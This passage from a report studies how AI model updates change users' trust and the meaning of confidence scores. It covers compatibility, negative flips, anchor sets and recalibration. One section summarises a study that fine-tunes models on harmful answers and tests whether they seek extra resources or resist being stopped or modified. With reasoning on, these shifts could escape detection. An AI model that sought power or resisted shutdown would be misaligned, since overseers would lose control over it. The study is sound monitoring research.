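Two errors remained large in a stricter test, which trained the predictor on eight models and applied it to the other two. The typical gap after adjustment was 0.138 for predictions that gpt-5-mini would succeed and 0.111 for predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Each gap kept its sign whichever other agent Cao left out. For most agents the errors were similar and small, and the data did not support a broad failure to transfer. The predictor was too confident about failure by nearly the same amount for Claude Opus 4.5 as for Opus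 4.6 (0.115 and 0.111 before the stricter test), so this update hardly changed its error.

Cao then tried to reproduce the two large errors on a second set of tasks, TerminalBench, and did not. For gpt-5-mini, no prediction of success reached 0.95, so Cao could not measure the error. For Opus 4.6, the gap was 0.062 over 45 decisions, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256, which is consistent with no error or with one twice as large as before. A buyer who replaces the model behind such a predictor therefore has a fair chance that the old scores still fit, but can't tell from the overall average whether the new model is one of the exceptions.

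## What happens to people who had learned when to trust the old version?

People who use a decision aid for months learn where it goes wrong. An officer may find that it is reliable on road movement but not on river crossings, and start checking only its answers about crossings. Psychologists call this understanding a mental model. An update can make it out of date immediately, even if the new version makes fewer errors.

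*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure this problem. A shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose aid predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that the advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps following its advice. If elderly patients are a tenth of all cases and all the errors fall on them, the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in five.

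### A game in which the aid changes halfway

Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game with a simulated AI called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, the player saw an object, such as a blue square, and Marvin's verdict on whether it was defective. Accepting a right verdict earned $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. The player could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, and players could work out the rule from the result of each round.

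At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict would earn $0.8 \times 0.04 - 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0$ dollars per round on average, the same as computing every time. Players could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin. A player who knew the rule exactly would earn $0.032 per round.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, the rule behind the errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For the third group, Marvin started misjudging objects it had previously judged correctly.

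Because the third group had to learn a new rule, it did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin for the whole game. Players with the compatible update did better than players with no update.

The payoffs explain why the third group lost so much. Suppose an experienced player keeps computing on the 20% of objects where the old Marvin was unreliable and accepts its verdicts on the rest. After a compatible update, the player still earns $0.032 per round. If the errors instead move entirely to objects that the player trusts, the average falls to $0.65 \times 0.04 - 0.15 \times 0.16 = 0.002$ dollars. A newcomer who accepted every verdict from the new Marvin would earn $0.010, five times as much.

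Marvin's errors in this game followed rules that were easy to state. In the full paper, Bansal and colleagues found that players learned simpler rules more easily and had more trouble when the errors were partly random. A language model's errors rarely follow a rule about two or three visible features. Staff may therefore have a vaguer idea of when the model errs than Marvin's players did, and so less to lose in an update, but they would also have more trouble learning when the new version errs.

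### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Let $m(x)$ be true if a particular user trusts the aid on input $x$, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the old and new versions. An update is locally compatible with that user if $h_2$ gets right every case that the user trusted and $h_1$ got right. It is globally compatible, or simply compatible, if $h_2$ gets right every case that $h_1$ got right. Few updates meet this standard, so Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

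$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

To test ordinary training, Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. They used two types of model on each of three tasks, which were predicting whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default, or a patient would die in hospital. The successor's AUROC was higher every time, but $C$ ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from logistic regression on hospital deaths, where the successor was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

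A mature aid is unlikely to have such a low score. If the versions have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the new errors can't outnumber all the errors of the new version, so

$$C \ge 1 - \frac{1 - a_2}{a_1}.$$

Accuracy can rise with a $C$ of 0.40 only if the old version was right less than 62.5% of the time. In the doctor's case, $C$ must be at least 0.979. But even that high score would not reassure the doctor much, because $C$ is an average over all patients and the new errors are concentrated among those the doctor had stopped checking.

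### What compatibility costs

A developer can train a new version to be more compatible. Ordinary training minimises the log loss, $L$. Bansal and colleagues add a term that applies only where the old version was right:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_1(x) = y] \cdot L.$$

An error then counts $1 + \lambda_c$ times as much if the old version got that case right. In the experiments, a developer could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but each further gain reduced accuracy by more.

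The loss itself shows where the accuracy goes. Take a yes-or-no question, and let $p$ be the true chance that the old version's answer is right, given everything the new version can learn from the input. The added term changes the probability $q$ that the new version should give to the old answer. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = (1 + \lambda_c)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

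With $\lambda_c = 1$, the new version gives a 57% probability to an old answer that has only a 40% chance of being correct, so it repeats that answer even though the opposite one is more likely to be correct.

The same formula also distorts confidence scores. It gives a probability of 75% to an old version's answer that has a 60% chance of being right. A version trained this way will therefore tend to be overconfident when it agrees with its predecessor and underconfident when it disagrees. This follows from the loss if the model is flexible enough to minimise it. The size of the effect in practice is an open question, but a developer who adds such a term to protect users' habits should expect to recalibrate the scores afterwards.

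Users differ in how much they need compatibility and in which cases they need it. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight in training to the cases a particular user had dealt with. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average and by about 300% for one user, though it made the trade-off slightly worse for a few others. They used records of students answering questions, and small decision-tree models that are easy to retrain for each person. An engineer section that mostly asks about bridges might want a model trained this way, but a vendor with millions of customers is unlikely to train a version of its main model for each one.

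### Negative flips in language models

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips make up a share $a_1(1 - C)$ of all cases, so anyone who knows the old accuracy $a_1$ can calculate this share from the compatibility score $C$, or the score from the share.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured negative flips in small open language models and tried to reduce them. The researchers, most of them at Apple, worked with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a general model to one task. They first trained an ordinary adapter for the old model and another for the new one. Then they trained a compatibility adapter on the new model. Where this adapter already predicts the right token, training pulls it towards the new model's probabilities, and where it doesn't, towards the old model's. These are the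 results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how an everyday description continues:

| Update | Accuracy: old | new | Negative flips | With compatibility adapter: accuracy | negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 78.1% | 6.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
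| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 69.9% | 2.3% |

The Llama update hardly changed accuracy, but one question in ten went from right to wrong (a negative flip) and about as many went from wrong to right. The compatibility adapter cut negative flips by 40%. Some of that reduction came from better accuracy overall rather than from imitating the old model, since the adapter also lowered errors of all kinds by 24%. Where the new model was far better than the old one, there were few negative flips to begin with and the adapter barely helped.

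Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that users can suffer when an aid replaces one wrong answer with a different wrong answer, because they may have learned to recognise and work around the old mistake. Neither $C$ nor the negative flip rate measures this kind of change.

The method requires training data for the task and the weights of both models. An army that runs open models on its own servers could use it, but a customer of a closed model would have to ask the vendor. The study excluded updates that change the model's token vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

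Counting flips from a single run can also mislead, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models, ten times each, and looked for changes larger than repeated sampling would normally produce. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, with better results on about 11% of the questions and worse results on 10%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with better results on 15% and worse results on 13%. For the Llama pair, a comparison of single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

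The Llama figures need some caution because the paper gives 426 changed questions in one place and counts that add up to 591 in another. A test that shuffled the version labels also couldn't rule out chance as the reason Qwen got worse on some questions. But among the Qwen questions that changed, the median change was nine answers in ten, so most of these changes are probably not sampling noise. All four models are small, and a larger model that is nearly always right has less room to change this much.

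How an update affects users depends on their field. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but better in economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law but better in the other three. A legal adviser who had learned to trust the old Qwen would have had a worse aid after the update, even though the model's average rose.

### Why a compatible update can still mislead

In the worked example of two versions, Version 2 could have kept all 75 of Version 1's right answers and added three more. The update would then be perfectly compatible ($C = 1$), with no negative flips, but staff who accept every answer scored 0.9 would still accept 18 errors, up from 5.

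Version 1 also got all 18 of those questions wrong. It gave only 5 of its wrong answers a score of 0.9, so at least 13 of the 18 had a score of 0.6 before the update, and staff used to check and correct them. Version 2 got no more of these questions wrong than Version 1 did, but it scored its wrong answers above the acceptance threshold.

A globally compatible update is supposed to be safe for any mental model. The catch is that the definition holds $m(x)$ fixed, so that the user trusts the same cases before and after. Staff who follow a confidence score don't do that. Their rule is

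$$m_v(x) = \text{true if } S_v(x) \ge 0.9,$$

which depends on the version $v$ through its scores. The rule stayed the same, but the set of trusted cases grew from 50 to 90. To protect these users, a developer would also have to keep the accuracy of the accepted answers from falling, and here it fell from 90% to 80%.

Conversely, a new version might get many old cases wrong but give them all low scores, so that the staff check them. Its compatibility score would be poor, but its users would accept no more errors than before. Marvin showed no confidence score, and players had only the look of each object to go by. With a score that was calibrated and informative in both versions, they could have followed it through the update without learning a new rule. This is a good reason to prefer confidence scores to personal experience as a guide, provided someone keeps the scores calibrated.

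### How people react when confidence misleads them

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game to find out how people respond when an AI's confidence scores stop matching how often it is right. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

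When the simulated AI behaved normally, 70% of its answers were right. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this condition calibrated, but by the usual definition the scores were too low, since every answer scored above 55% was right. The scores were still very informative. Believing only the answers scored above 45% would produce a correct decision 91% of the time, and participants in the control group decided correctly 89% of the time. People can evidently learn to use a score that isn't calibrated, as long as its relationship to accuracy stays the same.

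Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 normal ones. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and 78% of their decisions were correct. After the five wrong answers, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Five right answers with very low scores reduced earnings nearly as much, to 4.2 cents, but reduced bets less.

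In a further experiment, the number of confidently wrong answers varied:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet: up to question 40 | after question 40 | Correct decisions: up to question 40 | after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

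After five bad answers, participants eventually became almost as good as the control group at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their bets stayed low. A staff section in the same position might keep checking answers it could safely accept, long after the vendor fixed the fault. The effect of a single bad answer on betting could have been due to chance.

The distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the bad answers were all about maths, or all about trivia, participants lowered their bets by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. If an update harms an aid's answers on river crossings, staff may therefore also stop using its answers on road movement, which the update did not affect.

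A real update differs from this game because the scores don't go back to normal after five answers, so users have to learn what the new scores mean instead of regaining trust in the old ones. They also rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right. Participants who saw each result at once became too cautious, but staff who learn the outcome weeks later, or never, are more likely to carry on as before and accept the extra errors.

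Even officers who promptly learn whether each answer was right need many cases to notice that the scores have become less reliable. If answers scored 0.9 go from 90% right to 80% right, an officer who accepts 20 of them should expect four errors instead of two. But about one officer in eight would see four or more errors in 20 answers even if the aid had not changed.

Other experiments suggest that people judge a score by what they have come to expect from the system. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that people relied less on a moderately confident statement from a system that usually sounded sure than on the same statement from a system that usually sounded less sure. It also cites two earlier studies in which an overconfident system led people to rely on it wrongly even after it had become calibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision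 Efficacy* (2024), underconfident scores led people to disregard the AI's advice, so it improved their accuracy less. If a vendor corrects an overconfident model, its customers may therefore take the new, better-calibrated scores as a sign of a worse product.

### The explanation can change trust too

People also infer a model's confidence from the text around an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 online participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants saw an explanation but no confidence score, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own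 probabilities.

Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An update that lengthens a model's explanations could therefore raise trust even if its answers and scores stay the same. Some updates do lengthen a model's output, as in Guo's peer-review comparison, where the later Opus version wrote longer critiques.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's probability, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. When participants did overrule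 the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

### Would trained staff do better?

Almost all of this evidence comes from paid online workers on artificial tasks, so a military staff could fairly doubt that it applies to them. Trained officers know their subject well enough to notice an absurd answer about a bridge, whatever its score, whereas Marvin's players had no way to judge an object and Dhuliawala's participants saw made-up questions. Officers also have colleagues, procedures and much more at stake than a few cents. All of this could make them quicker to spot a bad update.

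Other differences could make an update more disruptive in practice than in the experiment. Marvin's players had formed their habits over 75 rounds, whereas staff may have used the old version for a year. A section that has written its acceptance threshold into a standing procedure may keep to it more rigidly than a player who can change strategy after each round. Officers also use an aid most when they are short of time and least able to apply their own knowledge.

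The objection applies more to the sizes of the effects than to the basic mechanism. A staff section is unlikely to cut its reliance by the same two cents in seven. But the mechanism is mostly arithmetic. If people skip checks on a group of answers and an update puts more errors into that group, more errors get through until someone notices, and expertise affects how soon someone does.

Few studies have followed people using real systems across an update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs and found that people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 changed how they phrased their requests, as if they had started exploring again. But these people had chosen to switch and knew they had a new model. Staff whose vendor changes the model under the same name get no such cue to explore again. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compared reviews of Character AI, a companionship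 app, across its versions, but did not follow individual users. Neither study measured whether people relied on the right answers. This literature lacks the experiment staff would most want, in which trained users work with a displayed confidence score while the model behind it changes.

### Updates that users cannot see or understand

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that updates create their own kind of opacity. Update opacity occurs when expert users cannot say why the current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. Suppose an aid classified a bridge last month as strong enough for a tank transporter, but this month, given the same reports, classifies it as too weak. The officer has to decide whether the new version has corrected an old error or introduced a new one. Hatherley worries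 that tired users will assume the newer version is right.

The same disagreement can arise between places as well as over time. If two headquarters update the tool on different dates, an officer who moves from one to the other may find that its name and screen are the same but a score of 0.9 means something different.

Hatherley expects update opacity to prolong the drop in team performance after an update, because people relearn more slowly when they don't understand what has changed. This argument is plausible, but Hatherley didn't measure the effect. Bansal's experiment found both the drop and the relearning, but didn't test whether explaining the update would have shortened them.

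One objection is that human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing the reasons. Hatherley replies that people can answer questions about why their advice has changed, that small updates can drastically alter a model's behaviour, and that one model affects far more decisions than one expert. The first reply needs amending for language models, because they can also answer such questions. But unless the aid keeps a record of the old version's work, the new version has no information about how the old one reached its answer, and can give a fluent explanation of the change that is made up.

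Hatherley finds the usual remedies incomplete. Explaining the current version's reasoning doesn't show users how it differs from the previous version. Compatible updates lose some accuracy, and nobody can compute a compatibility score where there is no agreed right answer. Developers could issue "update cards" that list what has changed, but Hatherley doubts that general information about a model would help a user interpret a particular answer.

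That doubt seems too strong for people who work with a confidence score. An officer deciding whether to check an answer needs to know only how often answers with that score are now right, not why the new version disagrees with the old one. A card could give that general figure. The staff in the worked example would know to change their threshold if they read "Answers marked 0.9 were right 80% of the time in our tests, down from 90%," though this wouldn't settle the dispute about the bridge.

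Staff who receive a notice for every small change will stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, therefore propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. They also point out that available information can fail to help the people who need it because it is buried in technical documents, arrives too late, or is too technical to use. OpenAI's notice about its image-encoding fault, for example, was public but appeared in a changelog for developers.

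## How can users find out that a score has changed?

Someone has to measure how often answers marked 0.9 are right before staff can learn that the rate has fallen to 80%. The vendor is well placed to do this because it has the new version first and already runs dozens of tests on it. But vendors rarely publish calibration figures with a release, and any they did publish would describe results on their own test questions. To find out what a score means in their own work, staff have to test the aid on cases from that work with known answers.

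### What vendors disclose

Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports on major models released after GPT-4 and list more than twenty, from ten developers, that contain no calibration metrics. The list includes OpenAI's models from GPT-4V to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's from Claude 3 to Claude 4.6. Some of the reports give accuracy on SimpleQA, but none compares the model's confidence with that accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer their review of nine releases as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Four of their models are also on Hu and colleagues' list, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

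Vendors sometimes measure calibration outside their release reports. When OpenAI introduced the SimpleQA benchmark in 2024, it found that every model it tested overstated its confidence, but a customer would have had to look for this result in the benchmark's paper.

Hu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no major release since GPT-4 had included an explicit evaluation of calibration, but their list ends before GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the fifth generation of Claude. Among the newer documents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has no section on calibration. The closest thing in its chapter on honesty is a test of factual questions that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. That is useful to anyone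 who assumed the old version was probably right whenever it didn't abstain, but it doesn't show how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, lists tests of reasoning, coding, tool use, images, languages and long documents, but not calibration. It refers readers to a separate page for further benchmarks. Neither review covers OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) or the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to October 13. A buyer of these models should check the documents for a reliability diagram or an ECE, rather than assume from the reviews that there is none. A dated copy is also useful, because OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publishing it.

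Vendors could produce calibration figures with little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most of the benchmarks in these reports already provide everything the calculation needs. A large customer such as a defence ministry could therefore require the figures in its contract. They would soon need replacing, though. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced the model's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9.

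### Setting up an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of cases with known answers, which staff score again whenever the model may have changed. Before building one, the integrator should remove the changes it can control by requesting a dated model version, if the vendor offers one, and recording every setting. These settings include the full prompt, the reasoning effort, the sampling temperature, the maximum reply length and the method that produces the confidence score.

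Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or which model to use, changed the labels that models gave to business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. They identify the step that extracts the label from the model's reply as one source of variation. A decision aid has a similar step, which extracts the confidence score. If the old version wrote "0.9" and the new one writes "about 90%", the aid's software might drop or misread the score, even though the model's confidence has not changed.

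The questions in the anchor set should resemble the ones staff ask, in the same proportions, and someone must have verified the answers. Staff should choose the questions by topic and difficulty, not by the old version's score. In the worked example, Version 1 gave 50 of 100 answers a score of 0.9, and Version 2 gave that score to 90. An anchor set with only the first 50 would have missed the 40 additional answers that staff began to accept, which included most of the new errors.

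The set must also stay secret. If its questions and answers end up in a model's training data, a new version may reproduce the answers, and its results will look better than they should. Complete secrecy is impossible with a closed model because every run sends the questions to the vendor. Staff can still withhold the answer key, get the vendor to promise not to train on their inputs, and replace some of the questions each time. The integrator should not use the set to improve the prompt either, since the aid would then do better on these questions than on others.

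Staff should run the set at every announced change and also on a schedule, because some changes are unannounced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A monthly schedule could leave such a change undetected for a month, so a section might run a few dozen questions every week and the full set less often.

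Staff should compare results case by case, because changes can cancel out in an average. For each question, they can record whether the answer changed, whether it is still right and whether its score crossed the acceptance threshold. The most urgent cases are wrong answers whose scores have risen from below the threshold to above it, because neither the accuracy nor the count of negative flips reveals them.

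### Why an unchanged model must be run twice

Some answers will change between runs of the same version. According to Kaplan, the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions also repeated its questions to the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without knowing this, someone who saw 7% of answers change after an update might blame the update for all of them.

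Staff should therefore run the anchor set twice on the old version, with identical settings, before comparing it with a new one. Suppose six of 200 answers cross above the threshold between these two runs and five cross below it. If 30 then cross above it after an update and four cross below, the update has almost certainly raised the scores. If seven cross above and six cross below, there is no sign that the scores have changed.

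Two runs on the same afternoon may understate the noise. When Kaplan ran an unchanged model on different servers, the results varied by up to about three percentage points. Customers of a closed model can't choose the server, so they should also spread some repeat runs over several days. The vendor might change the model during that time, which is a reason to do the first two runs close together.

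### A test that states what it could have missed

Kaplan's October 2026 study applies these precautions to disposition, its term for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. It used two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model would decline options that expanded its own resources or powers beyond what its task needed, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases. The study also used 35 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each answer was aligned, meaning it showed the desired behaviour.

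Every model answered every question twice. On the questions about resources and powers, the two runs typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then made changes of known strength to check that the test could detect them. Kaplan trained each model further on 6,000 medical questions, giving subtly harmful answers to a chosen share of them and correct answers to the rest. The table shows the change in Qwen3.5-9B's share of aligned answers about resources and powers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct answers.

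| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged. Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The range was plus or minus 3 points for this model and 4.3 for a second training run. The real uncertainty is greater because these ranges leave out variation between servers, which was about as large. They also apply only with reasoning on; with it off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often.

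The study measured behaviour, not calibration. Kaplan did not compare confidence scores with accuracy, or test closed models or vendors' updates. An early version had a category called "calibration and disclosure", but it covered whether the model admits its limits and avoids inventing references, and Kaplan left it out of the main experiments.

The method would transfer to confidence scores more readily than the results. Staff could test their procedure by mixing some answers that are right 80% of the time into the group marked 0.9 and seeing whether it detects the change. They should run the anchor set at the reasoning setting that the aid uses, and again if that setting changes. They should also check the results for each topic separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies showed no clear change, although one of them had fallen by about 18 points. An average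 over all questions could similarly hide a loss of calibration on river crossings.

### How many answers does it take?

Suppose answers scored 0.9 used to be right 90% of the time, and staff want to know whether the figure has fallen. Let $p_0$ be the old accuracy and $p_1$ the lower accuracy they want to be able to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the normal approximation gives

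$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

For a fall to 80%, the numerator is $0.494 + 0.337 = 0.830$. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 68.9, or 69 answers.

| Accuracy of answers scored 0.9 has fallen to | Labelled answers needed at that score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 20 |
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 253 |
| 88% | 1,471 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. A section can therefore detect a serious loss of calibration with a few days' work, but most sections can't check enough answers to detect a loss of two points.

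The approximation is slightly optimistic. With 69 answers, it sets the alarm at 11 errors, where about seven would be normal. The exact binomial false-alarm rate for that rule is 8%. Waiting for 12 errors lowers the rate to 4%, but leaves a 75% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 80%. Even at a 5% rate, a weekly test on fresh questions would give two or three false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a second run before anyone changes the threshold.

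These numbers count only answers with a score of 0.9. If half of all answers have that score, the anchor set needs about 138 questions, plus a margin in case the new version gives that score less often. Closely related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance in Kaplan's comparisons by up to three, and ten questions about the same bridge could have a similar effect. If the variance doubles, the anchor set needs twice as many questions.

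A score may have changed even if a test raises no alarm. If 62 of 69 answers are right (almost exactly 90%), the 90% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Staff should report that range with the result, as Kaplan does for disposition. The acceptance threshold of 0.875 from the earlier example with costs lies inside the range, so staff could not tell from this test whether accepting these answers was still worthwhile.

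A doubling of the error rate is harder to detect in a more accurate model. Users need 69 answers to notice a rise from 10% to 20%, but 793 to notice a rise from 1% to 2%. If staff trust an aid's answers when they score 0.99, they would need a much larger anchor set to check them.

Users need fewer cases to detect a change in the scores themselves, and they don't need an answer key. A two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 2.8 standard errors. If the difference between a question's scores in two runs of the same version has a standard deviation of 0.10, 32 questions are enough to detect an average shift of 0.05. Users will need more questions if the update moves some scores up and others down. This is a good weekly check, but users need labelled answers to tell whether the new scores are better or worse calibrated than the old ones.

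### When nobody learns the outcome

The simplest source of labelled answers is the aid's own past advice, once staff know how each case turned out, but military staff often don't find out. The aid may predict that a bridge will hold a tank transporter, but the convoy takes another road. Sometimes the only unit that knows the result of an operation can't share it. If no attack comes, staff often can't tell a false alarm from an attack they deterred.

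Even when outcomes arrive, they may arrive too slowly. A section that learns ten relevant outcomes a month would need seven months to collect 69. If the aid used a moving name such as `chat-latest`, the test would probably mix outcomes from several versions.

Staff also lack labels where they need them most, because they act on answers that score above the acceptance threshold without checking them. They learn how often the low-scoring answers are right, because they check those. To learn the same about the high-scoring answers, they can check a random sample of them. If they accept 100 answers a week and check five, they will have 70 checked answers after 14 weeks. The sample has to be random, because choosing answers that look suspicious would make the aid seem worse than it is.

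Random checks work only for questions that someone can settle by looking up a fact or inspecting a bridge. For predictions and judgements about an enemy, staff have to use substitutes.

**Exercises** have known answers because the organisers write the scenario. But scenarios tend to contain more attacks than ordinary weeks, and a different base rate is enough to change what a score means. Exercise reports may also be tidier than real ones, and a model may identify them as a test. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for resemblance to a test. The questions that looked most artificial did not show more drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring, but the study did not examine calibration.

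Historical cases have real evidence and real outcomes, but they may be in the model's training data, and an update can add more of them. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1. A crisis from spring 2026 could be a fair test of an older model, but its outcome could be in Fable 5.1's training data, so the update would appear to improve calibration. Unpublished cases from a unit's own archive are safer if the region and the enemy's methods are still similar.

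**Expert judgement** can cover current questions that have no known outcome. Experts should answer independently and before seeing the aid's answer, because they may otherwise just agree with it. Their mistakes also distort the test. If their answer key is wrong on a random 5% of yes-or-no questions, answers that are truly right 90% of the time will appear right $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$ of the time. Because both versions are marked against the same key, these mistakes distort a comparison between them less than an estimate of either one's accuracy. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models to label material on which expert disagreement reflects real uncertainty. It would make sense to leave such questions out of a decision aid's calibration test and not to rely on its scores for them.

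An anchor set could combine all of these, with separate results for each. If calibration gets worse on both archive cases and random checks, a shared error is less likely because the two have different weaknesses.

### What monitoring without answers can miss

Labels are scarce, but the software can automatically record other information, such as the kinds of report coming in and the average confidence score. Monitoring the incoming reports can reveal a new language or vehicle type, but it can't detect a model update, because an update doesn't change the reports.

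Average confidence does respond to some updates. In the worked example it rose from 0.75 to 0.87, which should have prompted someone to investigate. But the same rise would have been correct if accuracy had also reached 87%. The accuracy of an aid is

$$\Pr(C = 1) = \sum_s \Pr(S = s)\,\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = s),$$

and records without labels show only how often each score occurs, $\Pr(S = s)$. The other factor, how often answers with that score are right, can change without leaving any trace in them.

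The aid that labels vehicle movements, which scores every answer either 0.80 or 0.68, shows how misleading the average can be.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Border sector | 0.73 | 72.5% |
| Quiet sector | 0.70 | 82.5% |
| Border sector after the enemy adds decoys | 0.74 | 59.2% |

Moving to the quiet sector lowers average confidence slightly, although accuracy rises by ten points. The decoys raise average confidence slightly, while accuracy falls by about 13 points. An officer watching the average would see only a small change in either case, in the opposite direction from the change in accuracy. The number of alarms would rise after the decoys appeared, but it would also rise if the enemy were really preparing an attack.

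These records are still worth keeping because they take almost no effort and cover every answer. A sudden jump in the average is a good reason to run the anchor set early, but scheduled runs are still needed when the average is steady.

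## How is a score recalibrated, and what can recalibration not repair?

If answers scored 0.9 in an anchor set are right only 80% of the time, the simplest repair is to display 0.8 beside such answers instead. The integrator uses answers that people have already marked right or wrong to fit a calibration map from old scores to new ones, then applies the map to every later score before staff see it. The model and its answers stay the same. The four common ways to fit the map differ mainly in how much data they need and what happens when there is too little.

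### Four ways to fit a calibration map

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T$, which has nothing to do with the sampling temperature. For a single score $c$, the new score is

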